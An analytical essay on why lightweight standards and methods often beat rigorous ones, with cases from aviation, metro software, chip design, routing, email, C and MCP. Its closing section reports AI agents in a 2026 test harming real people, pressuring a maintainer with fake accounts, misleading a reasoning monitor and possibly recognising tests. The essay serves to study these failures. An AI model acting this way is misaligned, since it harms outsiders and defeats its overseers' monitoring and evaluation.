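Guérin's statistical model gives broader support for gradual adoption. It gave IPv6 only a 1.5 per cent chance of success, but would have given 75 per cent to a protocol that worked with the previous version and did not need the whole Internet to adopt it or other protocols to change. An earlier, preliminary study, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), found that compatibility was key for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols.

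These factors carry over to methods fairly easily. A team can use a model checker on one risky component, as Amazon's engineers did, and leave the rest of the system alone.

### How a small lead decides a contest

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when each person's choice of a technology makes it more attractive to the next person, small accidents early on can cause a market to settle permanently on one technology. That technology need not be the better one.

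Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between A and B for good. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 6. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, somebody who naturally prefers B will still choose A when

$$6 + n_A > 10 + n_B, \quad \text{or} \quad n_A - n_B > 4$$

For example, if 12 people use A and 7 use B, a newcomer who prefers B would get a payoff of 18 from A and 17 from B. The newcomer chooses A, which increases A's lead to 6, and from then on everybody chooses A.

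Before that point, the lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter, like a running score of coin tosses. If people who are exactly undecided follow their natural preference, the market locks in after 25 adopters on average, and A and B each win half the time. If A starts with a lead of 3, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. TCP/IP had several years' start on OSI, so on this account it could have won without a great technical advantage.

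The lead required for lock-in depends on how much each earlier adopter adds:

| Value added by each earlier adopter | Lead that A must exceed | Average number of adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 40 | about 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 400 | about 160,000 |
| 0 | No lead is enough | Never |

In the last row, somebody who prefers B gets 10 from B and 6 from A, even if A is a million adopters ahead. The market splits about evenly, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains. Network effects therefore can't explain the loss of a method that works just as well for a lone user. They fit the case of OSI well and may also have helped HTML, since more pages made browsers more useful, but they can't explain why most programmers don't write proofs.

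Other people's choices can still matter to a lone user, because technologies often improve as people gain experience with them. Arthur (1983) described this improvement in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* distinguishes these learning effects from network effects. Millions of programmers test their code, so testing tools, courses and experienced staff are plentiful, whereas the seL4 team had to build many of its own proof tools. Learning effects can hold a method back, but they are less likely than network effects to eliminate it. Arthur noted that if the improvements eventually run out, both technologies can share the market.

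Another version of the model resembles a contest between a light standard and a heavy one. Everybody has the same preferences. Option A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and each adoption adds 0.1. Option B is worth only 4 at first, but each adoption adds 0.3, so after more than 30 adoptions B is worth more than A would be with the same number. The first person takes A, and so does everyone else, so B never reaches that point.

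Puffert reports an objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argued that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. In this example, the subsidy would start at 6 for the first adopter, fall to 5.7 for the second, and reach zero by the 21st, for a total of 63. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 12 more to each newcomer than A would have been, so an owner who could charge for even part of the difference would soon recover the money. Puffert replies that people usually can't tell in advance which technology will turn out better. The strategy also requires B to have an owner, and an open standard may not have one.

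### Why one team might choose the lighter method

A team that works alone may still avoid a rigorous method because it does the extra work while others get the benefits. Thaler and Aboba found the same problem in multicast, a way of sending a video to many people at once. The sender transmits one copy, and routers duplicate it where the paths divide. Network companies must pay to add support to every router on the path, but the applications that send the video get the main benefit. Some of these companies also charged customers for the amount of data they sent, which multicast reduced. Application developers mostly sent separate copies instead, which uses more capacity but requires no changes to the network.

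The same mismatch partly explains why proof stayed rare, and it should matter most for safety cases, because the people they protect are usually outside the company that does the work. It poorly explains the decline of heavyweight software processes, because the US military both paid for the documents and was supposed to benefit from them, yet it changed its own standard.

For software processes, a better explanation is that people's needs changed faster than anyone could write them down. Standards can have the same problem. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* reports that the average time from first draft to publication was 469 days in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2020. If 2 per cent of users' needs changed each month, a specification frozen at the start would be about 27 per cent out of date after 469 days and 54 per cent after 1,170. The IETF does better because authors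 revise their drafts as they go, and engineers can build from a draft.

Changing needs are a reason not to insist on a complete specification at the start, but they don't rule out formal specifications. *Experiences Using Lightweight Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* (1998) describes three projects on software that protects spacecraft from faults. Engineers formally modelled the requirements very early, while these were still changing, and used what they learned to improve the ordinary written specifications. Changing needs also explain little about software whose requirements stay the same for years, such as a program that sorts a list.

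Finally, a team may get most of the gain from only part of a method. Gabriel thought the last 20 per cent of a "right thing" system took 80 per cent of the effort. Jackson and Wing said a proof usually takes about ten times as much effort as the specification it relies on.

Suppose a specification costs $20,000 and a proof another $200,000. Suppose also that automatic checks against the specification would prevent 80 per cent of the losses from errors, and that the proof would prevent the rest. The specification is worth writing if the losses would otherwise exceed $25,000. The proof is worth adding only if they would otherwise exceed $1 million, because it prevents only the last fifth of them. A project whose losses would fall between those two figures should stop at the checks, even if the team understands proof perfectly and has excellent tools.

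The argument depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, which is an assumption. A partial method does much less good where one remaining flaw can undo everything else. An attacker who needs only one way into a system may still get in after its designers have closed four out of five. Jackson and Wing also admitted that a large system needs several partial specifications, and that nobody understood well how to combine them.

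If these explanations are right, heavier standards and methods should do better under particular conditions:

| Mechanism | Where it can apply | When the heavier option should do better |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Standards that connect separate systems | Somebody pays the early adopters, or it works with the existing standard |
| Learning effects | Any standard or method | Others have already paid for tools and training |
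| The adopter pays while others benefit | Some standards and building methods, and especially methods for showing safety | The adopter also pays for failures |
| Needs change too quickly | Anything that requires a full specification first | Needs stay the same for years |
| Partial use gives most of the gain | Methods that a team can use in part | A single remaining flaw can cause a disaster |

### Hindsight, chosen cases and public money

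Reasons for a victory are easy to find afterwards. In the first version of Arthur's model, A and B are equally good, yet one of them always wins. Someone who then examined the winner would find that it had more users and was worth more to each of them, and might conclude that it had been better all along. Arthur (1983) warned against explaining history this way when technologies improve with use. Petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between about 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He thought steam might well have been preferable if both had been developed equally.

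The choice of cases makes this problem worse. If weight made no difference, the lighter option would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four contests, but that figure means little because the contests are famous partly for how they ended. Thaler and Aboba call their eight cases "only a sampling", and only two are failures.

People also stretch Gabriel's theory to cover winners that weren't simple. *What "Worse is Better vs The Right Thing" is really about* (2012) discusses Intel's x86 processors, which were harder to build efficiently than their rivals but could run software that people already owned. It also mentions Netscape's browser, whose programmers cut features and wrote poor code to finish within six months. The essay concludes that the real cause was competitive pressure, which can favour simplicity, compatibility or speed depending on circumstances. That is plausible, but if "worse"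 can mean any of these, almost every winner counts as "worse". If the question is only whether lighter designs win, x86 should count as a win for the more complicated design, at least until simpler ARM processors took over in phones.

Public funding is another reason to doubt that TCP/IP, the most famous lightweight winner, won because it was lightweight. Thaler and Aboba themselves say that ARPA's funding for the Berkeley version made the difference against its competitors. ARPA acted roughly like the sponsor in the model with a slow starter, paying the early costs until others had reason to join. A rich enough sponsor might have done the same for a heavier protocol, although OSI lost despite receiving public money.

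This objection is much weaker for methods. In software development, the US government used its buying power to support the heavier option by requiring a document-heavy process in its contracts, then abandoned that process.

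## Where have heavyweight methods held, and what held them in place?

Heavyweight methods have held in aircraft software, on some driverless trains and in parts of chip design. In these industries the maker either can't sell the product without using such methods or stands to lose a fortune if the product fails. In 1983 the US Defense Department tried to get more rigorous software from its suppliers with a compulsory programming language and a set of security ratings. Neither worked for long, mainly because the suppliers had plenty of other customers.

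### Aircraft software

An airline can't carry passengers in a type of aircraft that regulators haven't certified. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only whole aircraft and engines. Manufacturers usually show the FAA that their software is acceptable by following a 1992 guideline called DO-178B, or its 2012 extension, DO-178C. The guideline's strictest level, Level A, applies to software whose failure could cause a crash.

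*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where the target rate for such failures comes from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures to prevent. For none of them to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

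Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. DO-178B instead requires evidence that the software does what its requirements say. It sets 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. For example, developers must link each requirement to its code and tests, and people outside the development team must do some of the checking.

At Level A, testers must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software may open the engines' thrust reversers only if the plane is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a mechanic has switched on maintenance mode. Four tests are enough:

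| Test | On the ground? | Lever pulled? | Maintenance mode? | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the plane is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever's position, and tests 3 and 4 only in the maintenance switch. Testers write the tests from the requirements but measure how much of the code the tests run, so any code that no requirement calls for shows up as untested.

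DO-178B raised the initial cost of developing aircraft electronics by 20 to 40 per cent, according to AFuzion, a certification consultancy. *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, by AFuzion's Hilderman (2014), applies the same percentages to the cost of certifying software, so the baseline is unclear. The seL4 proof added proportionally far more, taking about nine times as much work as the kernel itself.

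When Rushby wrote, investigators had not blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service, at least among airlines operating to North American and Western European standards. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that met its requirements repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Rushby had already warned that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

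He also wasn't sure how much of the good record was due to DO-178B. He put the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse, and treated it as the chance that the software has a dangerous flaw multiplied by the chance that flawed software fails. Makers test complete aircraft so heavily that the chance of flawed software failing could plausibly be 1 in 1,000. The work done for DO-178B would then only need to have kept the chance of a dangerous flaw down to 1 in 10,000.

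Aviation suits a demanding guideline partly because new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, so a slow committee can keep up. Also, few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience. Their work needs a vast amount of oversight. The FAA leaves much of it to engineers who are employed by the manufacturers but approved by the FAA. Rushby concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

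DO-178B also held back formal proof, a more rigorous method than testing. Much of the standard specifically required tests, so a company that proved its code correct still had to do most of the testing, until DO-178C added rules for giving credit for proofs. Airbus found a more immediate benefit in CompCert, a formally verified compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code). Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert cut the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12 per cent.

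### A driverless metro line

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted to carry more passengers on one suburban line by cutting the gap between trains from two and a half minutes to two, which allows 30 trains an hour instead of 24. To do this, it needed software it could trust to keep the trains safely apart. Engineers proved the code using Hoare's logic. When the certification authorities asked for extra checks, the engineers used a newer technique, the B method, to write a formal specification of the safety-critical parts after the code had been written.

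Engineers used B from the start on line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. With this method, engineers first write a short mathematical model of what the software must guarantee, for instance that the doors open only when the train is stopped at a platform. They then rewrite the model several times, adding detail and proving that each version is consistent with the one before. The final version is close enough to code that a program can translate it.

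For line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, says this took 27,800 separate proofs. The tool completed all but 8.1 per cent of them automatically. The remaining 2,250 or so needed human help, which took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 16 proofs per working day. The seL4 proof took about 240 person-months for a tenth as much code, but that figure covers all the work, while the line 14 figure leaves out writing the models. The engineers on line 14 also proved only the properties that mattered for safety.

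Once the proofs were finished, testers reportedly found no bugs in the proved software, in the laboratory or on the line, and none appeared in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) describes the software as still reliable after more than 25 years, and quotes an RATP official as saying in 1998 that it "was almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY makes the tool and RATP promoted the method, so neither is neutral, but a serious fault on a busy driverless line would be hard to hide.

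### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel had no regulator to satisfy. In 1994 it emerged that its new Pentium chip sometimes got divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The lookup table the chip used to divide was missing some entries. Intel said that an error in a script had left out five. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) locates the fault in the chip's circuits and finds that a mathematical mistake left out 16 entries, five of which could cause wrong answers.

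Ordinary testing was unlikely to find this. An engineer who believes that no calculation can reach a table entry has no reason to write a test for it, and checking the algorithm by hand may strengthen that belief.

Intel considered the Pentium FDIV bug "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips. Its 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million, enough to pay for nearly 120 proofs the size of seL4's at the rates assumed earlier. Customers stayed with Intel, and sales of Pentium computers kept setting records. *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall* attributes this to a lack of alternatives, since Intel's main rivals didn't have competing chips out until late 1995 and 1996.

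Intel then adopted a formal verification process, which caught several bugs in the later Pentium 4 that could have caused a similar incident. Division was a good target for proof because everyone agrees on the right answer, and that answer stays the same however often Intel redesigns the chip. Intel also couldn't repair the circuit in a chip it had already sold, so it had more to gain from getting the circuit right the first time than a company that can send out a correction.

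### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the US Defense Department had software in at least 450 languages and dialects, by one widely cited estimate. It sponsored a new language, Ada, with strong automatic checks for errors. In 1983 it ordered developers to use Ada for all new mission-critical software, and in 1987 extended the rule to most of its other software. Developers who wanted to use another language had to request a waiver.

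The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) found that many projects ignored the Defense Department's requirement to use Ada or get a waiver. In 1994 Ada accounted for 33 per cent of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages, and C, which had never been on the approved list, accounted for 22 per cent. Yet the department had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, even though it approved most requests. Some managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada where it wasn't cost-effective. If everyone had applied, the officials in charge wouldn't have had the expertise to judge the requests. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that nobody at the Pentagon cracked down on the offenders.

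Ada was also hard to adopt. The early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and some were designed for machines that ran only Ada software. Meanwhile, commercial software outgrew the military market. In a sample of job advertisements from 1996, Ada made up fewer than 3 per cent of the references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23 per cent. Programmers who might need to leave the defence industry therefore had good reason to learn another language. The National Research Council thought many commercial firms chose C or C++ for the tools and skills around them, even when their own technical evaluation might have favoured Ada. These are the learning effects that Arthur described.

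The council's committee, chaired by Barry Boehm, wanted to keep requiring Ada for weapons and similar systems. It believed that Ada gave better quality there at a lower lifetime cost, though it admitted that the data on how languages affect projects were too weak to settle the matter. The department instead dropped the requirement. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told the armed services that they should still consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to choose another language. A year later, the department announced that it was closing the office that had promoted Ada (Route Fifty, *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*, 1998).

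Ada kept a niche in weapons, commercial aviation and other safety-critical systems. The code for Paris's line 14 is in Ada.

### The Orange Book

The Defense Department also wanted computers that could store secret files while people without clearance used the same machine. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, invited companies to submit commercial products for a security rating. The ratings rose from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. For A1, a company had to prove that its design was consistent with a formal security model, but it didn't have to prove anything about the code.

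The figures in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1. The Orange Book's developers had expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up.

Getting an A1 rating could take so long that the product was out of date by the end. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, went into development in 1984 and got its rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment started planning a secure system in 1981 and had it in full customer trials by late 1989. By then its hardware was old, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the system because he didn't expect it to sell enough copies. Export controls would have reduced sales further.

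Companies also found the rules hard to predict. Evaluators demanded extensive design documents even for the lower ratings, and one told companies that "security relevant" meant anything evaluators felt might be relevant to security. According to Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the ratings were explicitly for standalone computers, which became a serious limitation as organisations connected their machines.

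The government didn't buy many of the most secure products. Agencies would ask for strong security and then waive or weaken the requirement. A Navy trial of a secure message system found that the Orange Book's approach to secrecy made email almost unusable. In 1987 the government settled for requiring the lower C2 rating for systems that handled national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This worked, largely because companies were already getting C2 ratings for their standard products.

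In 1999 the Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book. It kept the heavy documentation at first, but vulnerability researchers found that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the scheme's American branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited them to narrow tests of particular features.

### What separates the successes from the failures

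| Condition | Aircraft software | Line 14 | Pentium division | Ada mandate | Orange Book A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can refuse permission to sell or operate | Yes | Yes | No | Only on paper | Only for some government sales |
| Failures are costly and traceable to the maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| The product changes slowly | Yes | Yes | No | Weapons do, office systems don't | No |
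| Experts can write down what it must do | Mostly | Yes, for safety | Yes | Varies by project | Partly |
| Few rivals can avoid the extra work and take the customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the time | No | No |

The last condition probably mattered most in the failure of the two mandates. If the highest rating costs a company $20 million to reach and each sale earns it $100,000, it needs 200 extra sales to break even. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, the first product to get an A1 rating. An aircraft maker with the same $20 million bill can't sell any planes until it pays, but neither can its competitors, so they can all pass the cost on to airlines.

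A large buyer can't make a mandate hold by its size alone. The Defense Department was a large customer, but software companies could ignore its rules and sell to everybody else, and the department often needed their products enough to buy them anyway. The US mandate for OSI had the same weakness, whereas ARPA could disconnect anyone who refused to adopt TCP/IP.

Intel's case suggests that a company may adopt formal proof even when it doesn't risk losing a licence, if failures are expensive enough. It also suggests that proof needs a stable specification but not a stable product, since chips changed quickly in the 1990s while the rules of division stayed the same.

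Five cases can't show which of five conditions are essential, especially when aircraft and trains meet nearly all of them. A regulator may also create some of the conditions itself. Aircraft designs might change faster, for instance, if certifying a new one were cheaper.

### Do accidents bring rigour?

Hoare (2009) concludes in *Retrospective* that trying to frighten people into using proof in software was a mistake, and that the prospect of lower costs worked much better. He recalls a general belief that fatal accidents, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade managers to consider proof. "This never happened", he wrote. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers first responded by testing more. Hoare thought this reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error in time. A company taken to court over such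 a failure could defend itself by showing that it had followed state-of-the-art practice.

The Pentium division error killed nobody, but it led Intel to use formal proof. Users usually absorb the harm from software errors a little at a time, whereas Intel had to pay an enormous sum at once. Ariane's engineers could also see which test they should have run, but there are far too many possible divisions to test them all. Intel's engineers already agreed on what the chip was supposed to do, so they could start proofs fairly soon.

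Accidents lead to stricter practice in aviation, where investigators publish the causes and regulators can change the rules for every maker at once. A software manager in 1996 who paid for proofs in response to someone else's disaster would have taken on a cost that competitors could avoid.

Hoare found that hackers had done more than accidents to interest the software industry in verification, which nobody had predicted. Each major attack cost the world an estimated $4 billion. Attackers also exploit flaws that no reasonable set of tests could find, so a company couldn't respond just by testing harder, as Ariane's managers had done.

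## What did the lightweight winners cost later?

Internet routing and email spread without a way to verify who sent a message, and the C language spread without protection against a common kind of programming error. Attackers have exploited all three gaps. Engineers have partly repaired each one, and the repairs measurably help. But most of the repairs began decades after the original design, and attackers have turned to the gaps that remain.

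### Routing on trust

The Internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989, to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP itself gives a network no way to check that an announcement is true. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block.

On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing 256 of YouTube's addresses as its own. A larger provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world, according to *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry. YouTube was announcing those addresses only as part of a block of 1,024, and routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller block, so YouTube lost its traffic. Refice's *YouTube Prefix Hijacking* puts the outage at two and a quarter hours.

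The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the address registries introduced in 2011. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce. Other networks can then reject any announcement that contradicts the record. Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have contradicted such a record.

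Many more networks benefit from signed records than check them. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, reports in *Routing security in APAC* (2026) that in February 2026 60.3 per cent of IPv4 routes matched a signed record, but only 26.6 per cent of the points it measures from had filtering. By late June, records covered 67.4 per cent of routes, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that China's own share rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July. Filtering does more good than the 26.6 per cent figure suggests, because many of the largest networks do it. Kentik finds that announcements contradicting a record rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

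Signing a record protects a network's own addresses at little risk, while filtering mostly protects other people's. APNIC says operators put off filtering partly because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. Signing lags too, though *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that 47 per cent of the IPv4 blocks without a record could get one with minimal technical effort.

A hijack in August 2026 got past these checks. It targeted Softaculous, whose Virtualizor software manages virtual servers, and which rented addresses from the German hosting company Hetzner. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), an unrelated network announced a block of 256 addresses and falsely listed Hetzner as the origin. Hetzner was announcing only the surrounding block of 65,536, but its signed record allowed blocks as small as 256, so the false route counted as valid.

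The diversion lasted about 33 hours. It also redirected the automated check that a certificate authority uses to confirm who controls a website, so the attacker obtained a genuine certificate and browsers showed no warning. A few servers received a malicious software update. Virtualizor can't list them all because the requests never reached its logs.

An engineer signing as Antonis wrote to a routing mailing list that he would bet the attack would have failed if Hetzner's record had covered only the large block. That is plausible, because filtering networks would then have rejected the smaller one. A newer record type, ASPA, lets a network list its providers so others can check more of the path. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* shows that ASPA would have exposed the false route if Hetzner had published a list. But early in 2026 only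 about 0.5 per cent of networks had published one, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) predicts that attackers will favour whatever nobody checks as origin checks improve.

### Email from anyone

The protocol that carries email dates from 1982 and lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Engineers later added three remedies:

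- SPF (2006) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, list the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (2007) adds a signature that the receiving server can check against the domain's public key.
- DMARC (2012) requires one of these checks to match the address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

SPF checks a return address that readers normally never see. A fraudster could pass the check with his own domain and still display a bank's address, which is why DMARC was needed.

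In 2023 Stefan Czybik and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin checked 12 million domains and found SPF records on about 57 per cent. Around a third of the domains with SPF authorised more than 100,000 addresses to send their mail, which restricts senders very little. Nobody can count DKIM the same way, because an outsider can't find a domain's keys without seeing one of its messages. EasyDMARC, which sells email security, found DMARC records on 48 per cent of 1.8 million leading domains in 2025, up from 27 per cent in 2023. Only about 8 per cent had a policy requesting that receivers reject mail that failed. Owners hesitate partly because forwarding and mailing lists can make legitimate mail fail too.

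Much of the recent growth came from a mandate by Google and Yahoo, which began requiring all three from bulk senders in February 2024. Google said unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65 per cent that year. Senders who refused risked losing access to a large share of their customers, much as ARPA's contractors risked losing access to the ARPANET in 1983.

### Memory errors in C

If a C programmer reserves space for 8 characters and the program receives 12, the program may write the extra 4 over whatever is stored next. An attacker who chooses those characters can sometimes take control of the machine. C doesn't check for this, which helped C programs run fast on the small computers of the 1970s. In 2019 Microsoft said about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors of this or similar kinds. Google found about the same share among serious security bugs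 in Chrome.

From about 2019, Google's Android team moved new work to languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Rust, instead of trying to rewrite its old code. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. The yearly number of these vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024.

The number fell so fast because old code gets safer as people find its bugs. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If Android had added no C or C++ after 2019, its 223 memory errors a year should have fallen to between 223/7.4 ≈ 30 and 223/3.4 ≈ 66 by 2024. The projection of 36 is within that range, although the team was still writing some C and C++.

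By late 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust, and Google had found only one potential memory vulnerability in them, which it caught before release. Google estimated the rate of such vulnerabilities in C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. People have had less time to search the Rust code, but that can't explain much of such a large difference. Google controls Android's code and tools and suffers when its phones are insecure. Plenty of other C code has no owner with both that control and that incentive.

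### Two standards for software agents

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, wrote standards for programs that negotiate and cooperate with one another. It defined 22 types of message in a logic of belief and intention. Agent *i* may "inform" agent *j* of a fact φ only if

$$B_i\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi)$$

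In words, *i* must believe φ, and must not believe that *j* already believes φ is true or false (Bif) or thinks one of the two more likely (Uif). This condition is exact, but no one can check it from the messages alone, and most programs have nothing that clearly counts as a belief. Researchers built tools for FIPA's standards, but the software industry largely ignored them.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data. An application requests a list of tools from a server, receives descriptions in ordinary language, and calls the tool it needs. A developer could write a simple server in an afternoon, but the first version had no standard way to control who could connect.

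OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025. The same month, a new version of MCP added authorisation based on OAuth, the system behind "sign in with Google" buttons. In that design, tool servers handled logins themselves, which worked badly for companies with a central login system. A version in June separated handling logins from serving tools, and tied each access token to one server so that a malicious server couldn't reuse it elsewhere. But authorisation remained optional. In July the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the Internet and tested 119 of them, all of which listed their tools without requiring a login.

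MCP got its main security fix within seven months, because its engineers could borrow OAuth and a few companies controlled most of the applications. The equivalent fix for routing took more than twenty years. Even with OAuth, a permitted tool can still return text containing malicious instructions that the model then follows. FIPA's heavier approach was no safer in this respect, since its final standards of 2002 had no security specification.

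### When does find-and-fix work?

| Design | Main repair | How far the repair has spread |
|---|---|---|
| BGP, 1989 | Signed records, 2011 | 67% of routes have records; 27% of measuring points have filtering |
| Email, 1982 | DMARC, 2012 | 48% of leading domains have a record; 8% ask for rejection |
| C, 1970s | Memory-safe languages for new code | Memory errors down from 76% to under 20% of Android's vulnerabilities |
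| MCP, 2024 | OAuth, 2025 | Optional, and missing from all 119 servers tested |

These repairs depended on somebody noticing the failure. Millions of people noticed when YouTube became unreachable, and its engineers responded within hours. The 2026 hijack was much harder for its victims to see. Thaler and Aboba also observed that attackers tend to leave a new protocol alone until it is popular. A quiet early period is therefore weak evidence of safety.

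Somebody also has to survive the failure in a condition to fix it. The harm done before a repair is roughly

$$\text{harm} = \text{failures per month} \times \text{damage per failure} \times \text{months until the repair has spread}$$

Suppose a flaw causes one failure a month and takes six months to repair. If each failure does $10,000 of damage, find-and-fix costs $60,000. At $1 billion per failure it costs $6 billion, and if the first failure is irreversible, there may be no repair. Routing, email and C caused a great deal of damage, but it was spread over many incidents that the Internet and its engineers survived.

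The design has to allow additions that help before everyone adopts them. A network can publish a signed record without replacing BGP, and Rust code can call C code. BGPsec is a more thorough remedy, but it protects a route only if every network along the route signs it. It became a standard in 2017 and has hardly any users.

Finally, whoever can make the repair needs a reason to do it. Google had one with Android, but when a network filters routes, much of the benefit goes to others. Gmail's rule shows that a powerful customer can provide a reason.

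### A failure that is hard to confirm as fixed

AI failures meet some of these conditions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise with live Internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

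AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own testing. One happened in January 2026, but an earlier search missed it and Anthropic discovered it only in August. Anthropic had seen no sign of anything this severe in its pre-release tests. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious case because the model's argument led the monitor, too, to conclude that the model's surroundings were simulated.

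The developers have good reasons to fix such behaviour, and they can retrain a model or restrict what it can reach. It is harder to tell whether retraining worked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
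|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence whether the fall after Mythos 5 happened because the newer Claude models behave better or just because they recognise the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so far more often.

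If a model suspected a test in 90 per cent of runs and never attacked in those, an overall attack rate of 1 per cent would mean a rate of 10 per cent in the runs where it suspected nothing. That would still be a big improvement on 60 per cent, but the calculation assumes that a model always mentions its suspicions, which nobody can check. There is also some independent evidence of real progress. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In its own re-creation of one incident, the newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. That 30 per cent is also a reason not to rely on the 1 per cent from the other simulation.

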